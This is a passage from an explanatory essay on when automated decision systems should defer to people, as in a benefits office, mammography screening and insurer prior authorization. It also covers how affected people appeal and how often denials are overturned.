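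The calculation favors the check because it assumes that no reviews go to ordinary people who look odd. Suppose 200 of the 340 ordinary cases were such false alarms, with the usual error rate of 3%. Reviewers would find only 6 errors among them and 28 among the other 140. The total would then be 276 errors, which is worse than with confidence alone, although unusual applicants would be as well off as before. The office would have to decide whether 40 fewer errors among the 200 unusual applicants justify 54 more among the 9,800 ordinary ones.

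### Novelty and likely error

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors don't measure novelty. Some use confidence, which reflects uncertainty about which of the known answers is right, and others use distance between features, which reflects how unusual a case is only in terms of the features the network learned for its own task. Learning to tell cars from trucks doesn't require a network to represent what makes a dog different from both, so it may confidently classify a dog as a truck.

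Their experiments support this. They trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. Given one photograph of a dog and one of a familiar subject, the check rated the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. They also tested 14 larger image models, setting each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, confidence-based checks also passed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images. With a language model trained to judge how two sentences relate, more than 92% of the examples from each of two other collections passed as familiar.

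The common remedies helped only in part. Larger models trained on more data represented more differences between images, but even the largest left some unfamiliar images indistinguishable from familiar ones. Adding an "anything else" category worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar cases that came later. Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of outliers improved results on most detection tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. At the benefits office, a model trained to be uncertain about unusual cases may become worse at deciding those it could have got right.

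Even a perfect novelty detector would miss most of the errors made by the office's model, because most of them are in ordinary cases. It would also flag many applicants the model gets right, since the model is correct for 60% of unusual applicants. Heng and Soh measured how well different scores rank errors, using an image model on seven collections of photographs, six of them altered or unusual versions of the original. Ranking by confidence gave a selective risk of 8.4%, averaged over all levels of coverage. Two plain distance checks did worse, at 9.8% and 11.3%.

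Heng and Soh base their own scores on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics. It implies that the best possible ranking uses a likelihood ratio between cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong. They approximate this ratio by measuring how much closer a new case is to past successes than to past mistakes. This reduced the average risk to 5.9%, and combining this measure with the gap between the model's top two scores reduced the risk to 5.0%.

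A benefits office should expect less improvement than these tests found. The gap between the top two scores did well on its own in the tests, which had up to 1,000 possible answers, but with only two answers it ranks cases exactly as confidence does. On product reviews from a changed mix of sources, the best combination achieved 13.6%, against 13.9% for plain confidence. The method also needs a record of the model's past mistakes, which the office will have only if someone has checked the model's decisions.

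Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, in *DEGRE* (2026), trained a small second model to predict when a group of medical image models would be wrong. It uses the group's average confidence and a measure of its uncertainty. Over 12 collections of scans, this reduced average selective risk by 68% compared with ordinary confidence thresholds. For three of the collections, Nguyen Hong and colleagues also sorted the rejected scans by type:

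| Method | Model failures | Unfamiliar scans | Ambiguous scans | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 20 | 0 | 78 | 98 |
| Novelty check | 14 | 70 − 14 = 56 | 0 | 70 |
| Trained second model | 17 | 42 | 19 | 78 |

The confidence threshold found no unfamiliar scans and the novelty check found no ambiguous ones, so a clinic that used only one would miss one kind of doubtful case. With each method, only about a fifth of the rejected scans were failures. The trained model found slightly fewer failures than the confidence threshold but sent fewer scans to a person.

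### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. It works with almost any model:

1. Collect n past cases that played no part in training and whose right answers are known.
2. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
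3. Sort the results from lowest to highest. For an allowed miss rate α, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new case, keep every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

If only one answer remains, the system decides the case. If both "pay" and "refuse" remain, it passes the case to a person.

Suppose the office has 999 audited cases and allows a miss rate of 1%. It takes the 990th result. If that result is 0.85, the office keeps every answer with a probability of at least 15%. An applicant with a 90% probability of refusal gets an automatic refusal, while one with an 80% probability goes to a reviewer.

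The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the old cases and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. The new case's result is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the sorted list, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the first 990. This holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated.

A change in the law breaks the assumption. If the audited cases date from before the rise in the savings limit, the model will appear reliable for applicants with $8,000 in savings, and the system will keep refusing them automatically. The office would have to audit new cases before relying on the guarantee again.

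Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all applicants. A miss rate of 1% allows 100 misses a month, and all 100 could be among the 200 unusual applicants. The office could calibrate separately for this group, but collecting 999 such cases would take five months even if it audited every one.

The method also gives the office no control over its workload. To cut errors from 374 to 100, the software would have to pass at least 274 wrong decisions to a person. If one in five of the cases it passes on is wrong, the office would have to review about 1,370 cases a month. An office that can review only 500 would have to accept a higher miss rate.

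### Learning to defer

All of these methods estimate whether the model will be wrong, but a review helps only if the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right. If the office's reviewers got 5% of their cases wrong, its 500 reviews would add 25 errors, raising the totals in the routing calculation to 287 and 267.

Learning to defer trains the routing rule on the performance of both. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, set out the standard loss function. Let d(X) be 1 if the system passes case X to a person and 0 if it doesn't, and let h(X) be the person's answer. Training minimizes

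E[(1 − d(X)) · l(f(X), Y) + d(X) · l(h(X), Y)] + c · P(d(X) = 1)

The first term counts the model's mistakes on cases it keeps, the second counts the person's mistakes on cases the model passes on, and the third adds c for each review. If a mistake counts as 1, c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. The best rule is to pass a case to the person when the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by at least c. With a perfect reviewer, this is Chow's original rule.

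If c is 0.1, a case should go to a person when the model's error rate exceeds the reviewers' by more than 10 percentage points. If the model gets 40% of foreign sick-pay cases wrong and reviewers get 5% wrong, the difference is 35 points, and the cases should go to a person. If the model gets 30% of cases involving intermittent illness wrong and reviewers get 25% wrong, the difference is only 5 points, and the model should keep them. Chow's original rule would have sent these cases to a person too, because the model's 30% error rate is above 10%. Either way, at least a quarter of these decisions would be wrong, and the office would do better to get its reviewers the medical evidence they lack.

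The benefit of deferring a case also depends on which reviewer receives it. A case about foreign wages may be easy for one caseworker and hard for another. Soen and colleagues note that simple score-based rules can fail when experts are specialized or the mix of cases changes. Their method uses two reweighted versions of the data, one favoring cases that the model handles well and the other favoring cases that the expert handles well. It defers a case that fits the expert's version better. In their experiments, the method was competitive with others and more robust when they corrupted the data.

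An early medical study shows how much the details of such a rule can matter. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the model's uncertainty to the routing rule. In diagnosing fluid around the lungs from X-rays, their system deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for a version without the measure, and got the same F1 score of 0.96. (The F1 score combines missed diagnoses and false alarms.)

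The routing rule is itself a trained model, so it can be wrong about unfamiliar cases too. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the rule, so its output can be "defer", "don't defer" or both. Fang and Nalisnick report safer decisions on tasks from image classification to identifying hate speech. Conformal prediction's guarantee depends on exchangeability, so it is weakest when the cases have changed. Montreuil studies deliberate attacks on routing rules and ways to defend against them, which would matter to an office if fraudsters learned to keep their applications away from reviewers.

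The greatest practical obstacle is probably a lack of data. To train the rule, the office needs cases for which it has the model's answer, a reviewer's answer and the right answer. Most offices record only the reviewer's answer and treat it as right. Training on those records would make every reviewer look perfect, and the rule would send cases to reviewers who are no more accurate than the software.

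### Plain rules and random samples

An office can also list conditions under which a person must decide, such as a missing field or a contradiction. For example, an applicant might list one employer when her tax record shows three. These rules need no training data, and a caseworker can explain to an applicant why her case went to a person.

The office could even write a rule that covers the woman with the joint account. It could add the question "Can you freely use all the money in these accounts?" and send everyone who answers no to a reviewer. If 1% of applicants answered no, that would take 100 of the 500 reviews. But a rule covers only cases someone has thought of, and each new rule uses up reviews that other applicants might need more.

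The office can find problems that nobody has thought of by auditing a random sample of the cases that the software decided with no sign of doubt. A reviewer decides each of these cases afresh. Without such audits, the office has no unbiased estimate of the software's selective risk, which is its error rate on the cases it decides itself, because the cases it passes to a person are unusually hard and the applicants who appeal are not a random sample.

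With small samples, it takes a long time to estimate the error rate precisely. If the office audits 50 cases a month, it will have 600 after a year. With the novelty check in place, the software is wrong in 242 of the 9,500 cases it decides each month, or 2.5%, so the auditors should find about 15 errors. That would put the selective risk between about 1.3% and 3.8%. The sample would include only two or three unusual applicants, too few to draw conclusions about them. The office should therefore sample more heavily from groups it worries about and adjust for this when it estimates the overall rate.

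### Unequal effects on groups

In the routing calculation, choosing which cases to send to a person by confidence alone lowers the software's error rate on the ordinary cases it decides from 3% to 2.2%, but leaves its error rate on the unusual cases it decides at 40%. Among applicants who get an automatic decision, those with unusual cases are therefore 18 times as likely as those with ordinary cases to get a wrong decision, up from 13 times.

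In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that abstention widened the gaps between groups in five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. They chose collections in which models are known to rely on shortcuts. In the X-rays, for example, a model can learn to look for the chest tube that patients with fluid around the lungs often have. It then fails on patients with the fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

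For each collection, Jones and colleagues trained a standard model, raised the confidence threshold step by step and tracked the accuracy for each group. Average accuracy rose every time. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. The worst-off group's error rate therefore grew from about 1.5 times the other group's to five times.

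When a model identified hair color in photographs of celebrities, its accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy fell further as it abstained more. Jones and colleagues prove that this will happen if the model is wrong about a group more than half the time and its confidence follows a symmetrical, roughly bell-shaped pattern. In such a group, the model's right answers tend to have low confidence, so those cases go to a person first. This could happen at the benefits office after the savings limit changes, when the model is wrong about nearly everyone with $8,000 in savings.

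They had more success with a training method that minimizes the error of the worst-off group instead of the average error. These models were about equally accurate for all groups before abstention, and abstention improved accuracy for every group. But developers have to know who belongs to which group during training. An office may have no record of who has a fluctuating illness, and it can't label a kind of applicant it has never seen.

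Later work mostly supports the warning. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) compared methods that decided between 75% and 100% of cases. Abstention reduced errors but did not make the predictions more balanced between demographic groups. On five of six fairness measures, the best method was one that never abstained. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the problem to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about small subgroups, which broad categories such as sex or race can hide. It also cites a result in favor of abstention, which is that a system that has to decide every case can't always satisfy certain definitions of fairness.

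The gaps between groups aren't always large. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how students will answer questions and abstain in 20% of cases. Abstention rates were between 19% and 22% for every gender, but rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. The paper doesn't treat this as unfair, because it found no group whose cases the models deferred more often than their difficulty warranted.

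Whether a higher abstention rate harms a group depends on how the cases the model passes on are handled. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases the model decided, and left the harms of abstention to future work. With the benefits office's novelty check, the software is still wrong in 40% of the unusual cases it decides, but it decides only 40 of them. Counting the reviewers' decisions, the error rate for unusual applicants falls from 28% under confidence alone to 8%. However, 80% of them have to wait for a reviewer, compared with 3.5% of ordinary applicants. The lower error rate is worth the wait only if the review is quick and competent.

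### Mammography

Breast cancer screening offers some of the best evidence on machine routing, because researchers can later find out which women had cancer. In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists are scarce, so there is a strong case for using software to decide which scans need the most attention.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, presents CoDoC, a learning-to-defer system for medical images that learns when to rely on an existing AI tool's reading and when to defer to a clinician. On a large set of past UK mammograms, it would have produced 25% fewer false positives than the standard process of two readers, without missing more cancers. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as hypothetical. The researchers worked out the results from old records, so the study couldn't show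 how radiologists would behave if software chose their cases.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested routing on actual patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

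Radiologists in the AI group had 44% fewer scans to read. They also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

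| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial doesn't establish the 12% reduction that news reports described from the first row, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. It was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and it did. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). Some of the other additional cancers found might have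 appeared after the follow-up ended, or never caused harm.

MASAI is strong evidence that software can direct experts' time without making screening worse. It is weaker evidence for letting software decide cases alone, because at least one radiologist read every scan. The trial also can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks on the images. It used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists in one country, and collected no data on race or ethnicity. It therefore can't rule out the kind of gap between groups that Jones and colleagues found.

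A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, suggests a limit to routing by score. It compared two versions of the software, including the one used in MASAI, on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader, and the upgrade would not have helped. This limit is less serious than it looks, because many interval cancers aren't visible at the time of screening. Ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of them on the earlier scan.

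Other trials have used software differently. In ScreenTrustCAD, also covered by the *Ten Years* review, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and the pair found at least as many cancers as two radiologists did. In ScreenTrustMRI, AI picked out high-risk women for an additional MRI scan after the radiologists had found nothing. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the high-risk women who had the MRI had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". In November 2026, England launched a three-year trial of AI-assisted screening. It will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

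A benefits office would find it much harder to run such a trial. If screening misses a growing cancer, the woman usually develops symptoms and doctors record the diagnosis. But an applicant wrongly refused by software appears in the office's records only as a refusal, unless she objects or an auditor happens to pick her file.

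## How an affected person can appeal

An appeal can catch errors that abstention misses, because an applicant can object even when the model is confident. A confidence threshold is unlikely to refer the woman with the joint account or the applicant with 156 payslips to a human reviewer. But either could object to a wrong decision, because the first knows she can't touch the money in the account and the second knows how little her three jobs pay.

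An appeal happens only if the applicant pursues it, so a wrong refusal stands when she doesn't notice the error, or when she gives up and borrows from her sister.

### From notice to filing

An appeal begins with a notice, which should tell the applicant that software made the decision. Otherwise she may argue the wrong point. If she believes a caseworker read her covering letter, she may try to explain herself better, when the software never received the letter.

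She also needs the reasons for the decision. If the notice reads "Your savings of $8,000 are above the $6,000 limit," she can compare the figure with her bank statement and look up the limit, neither of which she could do if it read only "You do not qualify." Anyone who knew that the change in the law had raised the limit to $10,000 could spot the mistake from the notice alone. If a learned model applies no such rule, the office has to generate an explanation from the model's behavior.

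She then has to find the error and gather evidence before the deadline. The office reconsiders, and if it stands by the refusal, she may be able to take the case to an independent body. People with good cases drop out at every step. If 70% of them got through each of six steps (notice, grounds, error, evidence, reconsideration and independent review), only about 12% would get through all six.

US health insurance shows how few denials can reach independent review. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, a 2026 report from the health policy research organization KFF, covers insurance that people buy for themselves through the federal website HealthCare.gov. In 2024, insurers denied about 85 million claims for payment from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed about 263,000 of these denials, or 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered,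 and patients took about 4% of the upheld denials to an independent reviewer. Those were about 5,900 known cases, or one in 14,000 denials.

Many of the denials were probably correct, or too small to argue about. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims, made up 25% of the reasons insurers reported. But many patients also don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. Even regulators can't always learn why a claim was denied, because the most common reason insurers reported was "other", at 36%.

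Appealing takes strength as well as knowledge. Lipschutz's *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* describes an 82-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis who entered a nursing facility after breaking her leg. Seven days later, she received notice that her insurer would stop paying. She appealed that decision and five more over the next six weeks, spending an estimated 20 hours a week on records and phone calls. After the last denial, she left the facility, her wounds worsened, and she needed an amputation. Lipschutz works for an advocacy group that chose the case to make a point, so it does not show how often this happens.

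### Recourse and contestability

An explanation can help an applicant by offering recourse or by making the decision easier to contest. Recourse means learning what to change so that a future application succeeds. Contestability is how far she can find and show what is wrong with the decision she already has. "You would qualify with $2,000 less in savings" offers recourse but assumes the refusal was right. If her savings include money in a joint account that she can't use, she needs to know that the office counted it in order to contest the refusal.

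Much of the research has concentrated on recourse, most often using counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, usually the smallest one the software can find. The applicant with 156 payslips might learn that the office would have paid her if she had had fewer than 26. This is terrible advice, because she would have to give up two of her jobs and more than half of the third, but it is much more useful for an appeal. Now that she knows the software counts payslips, she can point out that three small jobs produce many payslips but little money.

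Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much such a lead can help her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a decision can be wrong. A decision is wrong given the data if the true probability for people with the same data would put the applicant on the other side of the office's threshold. It can also be wrong about the person, whatever the data suggest. Refusing the woman with the joint account is right given the data but wrong about her.

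Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods can't show that a particular decision contains either kind of error. Suppose the software refuses an applicant with 27 payslips but would have paid her if she had 25. If applicants with 25 and 27 payslips deserve the same answer, one of those decisions must be wrong, but it could be the decision to pay. Similar people also sometimes deserve different answers. A lender can reasonably refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

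The same problem affects LIME, a method that approximates a model's behavior near one case with a simple weighted sum. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval. If this is a mistake, as it seems to be, some of the model's probabilities near her case are wrong, but her own refusal could still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar limit for Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts that are enough to keep the decision the same. Nearly every model makes some errors, so an office could accept all of this evidence and still stand by its refusal.

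In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) count a decision as contestable if the affected person has evidence strong enough to trigger a review, even if it is not strong enough to overturn the decision. A counterfactual can sometimes provide that evidence. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has good grounds to demand a review, even if the employer can also cite his lack of experience.

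More often, the counterfactual is only part of the case for an appeal. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill jobs after a personality test. His complaint would have had to include the counterfactual that a better score would have got him an interview, but he would also have had to show that his illness lowered his score and that it didn't affect his work.

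Much of the dispute is therefore about what an explanation has to achieve. Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside and ask whether the evidence proves an error, while Huang and Grote ask whether it justifies another review. If the benefits office reviews every appeal anyway, the stricter standard of proving an error is more useful, because applicants need help finding evidence that will change the reviewer's mind rather than help getting a review.

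Huang and Grote are fairly pessimistic, even by their own standard. Many counterfactuals are true of any decision, and an organization can disclose the one least likely to cause it trouble. A model might reject a woman of color who would have succeeded only if she had been both white and a man, so a test that changed only her race or only her gender would not change the result. Three such characteristics require testing seven combinations, and ten require 1,023.

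A person with an unusual case also needs to know why the usual pattern doesn't fit. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The right counterfactual explanation would show him that his diet was decisive, but he would need enough medical knowledge to explain why that reasoning fails for him.

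### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should lead an organization to reverse a decision by its own standards.

The simplest ground for appeal is wrong data. If an applicant can prove that her income was $900, not $9,000, and the model would approve payment at that income, the office can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. A counterfactual is an indirect way to find such an error. Huang and Grote recommend that organizations simply show people their records and ask whether they are correct.

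Another kind is a relevant fact that the model has no input for, such as who controls the joint account. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for ideal models, using more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the office can't rerun its model with the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters.

The third kind is disagreement among models that the office could equally well have used. Suppose that, of 100 models differing only in their random seeds, 30 would pay an applicant and 70 would refuse her. Only one answer can be right given her data. If that answer is to pay, 70% of the models are wrong about her, and if it is to refuse, 30% are. A model picked at random is therefore wrong about her with a probability of at least

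min(share that would pay, share that would refuse) = min(0.30, 0.70) = 30%

This assumes that her data are correct and that the office has no good reason to prefer the model it uses. At the costs assumed for Chow's rule, the office should review any refusal with more than a 2.5% chance of error, so even a split of 97 to 3 would justify a review. Freiesleben and colleagues want organizations to tell people how much the models disagree about their cases. The test would not help the woman with the joint account, since all 100 models would refuse her because they all lack the same fact.

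Both papers also favor letting people query the model with inputs they choose. Behm could have tested whether the personality score mattered, and then whether anything else did. Huang and Grote accept that the number of queries has to be limited, because with enough of them someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Most people also wouldn't know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest giving them case workers who understand the model and the law. That would cost much more than an automatic explanation.

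Another reason to offer explanations and a "credible second look", according to Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), is that people are more willing to accept even an unfavorable decision if they understand the reasons for it. This is welcome when the decision is right, but a clear and courteous explanation could also persuade someone not to appeal a wrong one.

### Prior authorization in Medicare Advantage

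Some of the most detailed figures on what happens after people appeal come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the US public insurance for older people and some people with disabilities. The figures cover appeals about prior authorization, an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, or about 470,000, and left about 3.6 million unappealed. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000.

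These figures combine denials made by people with denials in which software played a part, without separating them. They are evidence about appeals, but we can't use them to judge how accurate the algorithms are.

An overturned denial doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher quoted by the trade journalist Connole, wants insurers to explain each reversal because it could also result from a billing-code error or a change in the patient's condition.

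Depending on the insurer, patients and doctors appealed between 1.6% (Kaiser) and 19.9% (CVS) of denials, and between 51.0% (Kaiser) and 95.5% (Centene) of appeals succeeded.

### Denials that nobody appealed

It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of all the denials were wrong. That would be true only if the denials nobody appealed were as weak as the ones that people did appeal. Counting every overturned denial as wrong and every upheld one as right, the share of all denials that were wrong is

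w = 0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × u

where u is the unknown share of wrong denials among those that nobody appealed.

| Assumption about denials that nobody appealed | u | Wrong denials | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None were wrong | 0% | 380,000 | 9.3% |
| Enough were wrong to make the overall share 13% | 4.2% | 530,000 | 13% |
| They were wrong as often as the appealed ones | 80.7% | 3.3 million | 80.7% |
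| All were wrong | 100% | 4.0 million | 97.8% |

The appeals data alone therefore put the number of wrong denials between 380,000 and 4.0 million. Narrowing that range requires examining denials that nobody appealed.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had experts review a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The resulting report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), estimated that 13% of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. By comparison, in 2014–2016, insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that patients and doctors appealed.

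The most likely reason for the gap is that people appeal when they have a strong case. The two figures also measure somewhat different things, because an insurer may reverse a denial after receiving new documents, and the 75% includes denials of payment for care patients had already received. The 13% is too old to use as an estimate for 2024, but it is a good reason not to apply the overturn rate to everyone.

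It also suggests that appeals leave many wrong denials uncorrected. According to HHS OIG, insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorization requests in 2018 and overturned about 86,000 of those denials, or 6%, on appeal. If 13% of denials were wrong that year too, appeals corrected fewer than half of the errors.

Some evidence suggests that many people who don't appeal have strong cases. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, and insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials every year. If people had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and lowered the success rate. But the mix of denials may have changed over those years, so this evidence is only suggestive.

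### Care after a hospital stay

In June 2026, HHS OIG published two reports on requests for care after a hospital stay, using June 2024 data from 19 Medicare Advantage insurers. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings the results together. The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate.

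| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals succeeded most often for the kinds of care where people appealed least. This fits the idea that people with strong cases appeal first, although the three kinds of care differ in other ways too. For rehabilitation, the success rate ranged from 14% to 86% depending on the insurer, which is hard to explain by the merits of the cases alone. Even for patients who eventually got their care, an initial denial delayed it by five to six days on average.

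One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests for skilled nursing facilities. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, reports that its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, overturned 99.7% of appealed nursing facility denials. Insurers and contractors initially denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else.

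Algorithms may have contributed to these denials. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from an association of care providers, describes naviHealth as using an algorithm, and the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* cites a report by the news site STAT that the company uses AI to assess how much care patients need. But HHS OIG compared contractors, not decision methods, so its figures can't show how many of naviHealth's denials followed an algorithm's output, or whether a person working without one would have done better. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny with the help of technology such as AI.

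### Three insurance markets in 2025

New federal rules have made it possible to compare Medicare Advantage with Medicaid managed care, in which private insurers cover people with low incomes, and with the Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance through HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures from the largest insurers in each.

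| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Urgent requests denied | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Appealed standard denials overturned | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Median response, standard requests | 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 days |
| Median response, urgent requests | 0.4 days | 0.8 days | 1 day |
| Deadline for standard requests in 2025 | 14 days | 14 days | 15 days |
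| Deadline for standard requests from 2026 | 7 days | 7 days | 15 days |

The deadline for urgent requests is 72 hours in all three markets. These times apply to the insurer's first decision, not to appeals. Insurers don't have to report how often they miss a deadline, and some patients could wait a long time even though the median is one day.

The fall in Medicare Advantage's overturn rate, from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025, may not be real. The 2025 figure covers only large insurers and standard requests. KFF also weighted it by enrollment, so an insurer with few appeals can count as much as one with many. Insurers had to publish only percentages, so one that reports overturning 0% of denials may have received no appeals.

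### Independent review

Outside review may partly explain the gap between Medicare Advantage and the other two markets. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two markets have no automatic outside medical review. HHS OIG has suggested that insurers are more careful in reviewing their denials when they know an outsider will check them.

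KFF offers a less flattering explanation. An insurer's public quality rating suffers when an independent reviewer disagrees with its decision, so an insurer that expects few appeals might deny freely and give in to anyone who appeals, before the case reaches the reviewer. Under either explanation, an overturn rate partly reflects the insurer's incentives and is a poor guide to how many of its first decisions were wrong.

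An automatic second review greatly helps patients because they don't have to ask for it. In the Marketplace, where patients must start the outside review themselves, about 96% of those who lost their first appeal on a claim for payment didn't request one.

After a patient wins an appeal, the insurer can send another notice that it will stop paying. Lipschutz cites figures from Acentra, which reviews insurers' decisions to stop paying for nursing care in 29 states. In Medicare Advantage, 27% of the notices that payment would end were repeats during the same stay. When patients appealed repeat notices, Acentra's reviewers disagreed with the insurer 77% of the time.

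### Appeals against online platforms

The numbers are far larger in content moderation, where platforms remove posts and suspend accounts. EU law lets users challenge these decisions through the platform's own appeal system. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work*, a blogger's tally of the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, puts the reversal rate at about 40% and attributes most of the total to a few very large services.

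A reversal rate of 30% doesn't show that platforms make better first decisions than health insurers. Users can often appeal in a minute from the same app, so people with weaker cases are more likely to try. Like the insurance figures, the Commission's total doesn't separate decisions by software from decisions by people.

Few users take a rejected appeal to an independent body. Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026. Platforms were rejecting nearly 58 million appeals a year, according to the Commission's figures. Even if every complaint had followed a rejected appeal, the center would have received about one for every 2,400 rejections. However, other dispute bodies exist, and the center doesn't cover every platform. The center has described such bodies as Europe's best-kept secret, according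 to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*.

### Appeals written with AI

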